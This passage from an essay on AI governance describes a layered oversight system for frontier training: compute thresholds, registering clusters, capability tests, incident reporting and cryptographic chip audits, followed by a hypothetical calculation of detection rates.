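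Several proposals combine these methods, using cheap, crude measures to decide where to apply expensive, intrusive ones. Capability tests are the usual second stage after a compute threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that these tests have no standard method and that different examiners can get different results. Belfield describes a sequence that starts with notice of large training runs and could later add risk assessments, data centre audits and independent tests before release.

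Applied to the five cases, a layered system might work like this:

1. Owners register very large clusters, and cloud companies identify their largest customers. This brings in the frontier run, the climate model and the company with the internal agents.
2. Each registered user states what it is doing. The laboratory declares its climate model, accepts occasional checks and has no further duties.
3. Frontier developers give examiners access to their models and keep records of internal use. A regulator can also call in a model below the threshold if tests show that it is unusually capable, as the European Commission already can. This brings in the efficient model.
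4. Companies that serve models to the public screen requests and maintain the means to withdraw a model. Small hosts have simpler duties.
5. Serious incidents have to be reported whatever the size of the model or cluster, and laws on harmful uses apply to everyone. This is the main protection against the fraud and the agents' break-in.

The data centre checks need not reveal much. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. That privacy suits the early layers, where most of the people inspected have done nothing wrong.

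Layered oversight can reduce false alarms, but later checks can miss dangerous projects because the first filter never passed them on. Suppose, hypothetically, that size thresholds pick out 80% of dangerous projects and closer inspection recognises 90% of those. The system finds 72%, and even perfect inspectors could find no more than 80%. If incident reports, whistleblowers and capability tests brought in half of the projects that the thresholds missed, inspectors would see 90% of the total and recognise 81%. A layered system therefore needs to find some projects by means other than cluster size.
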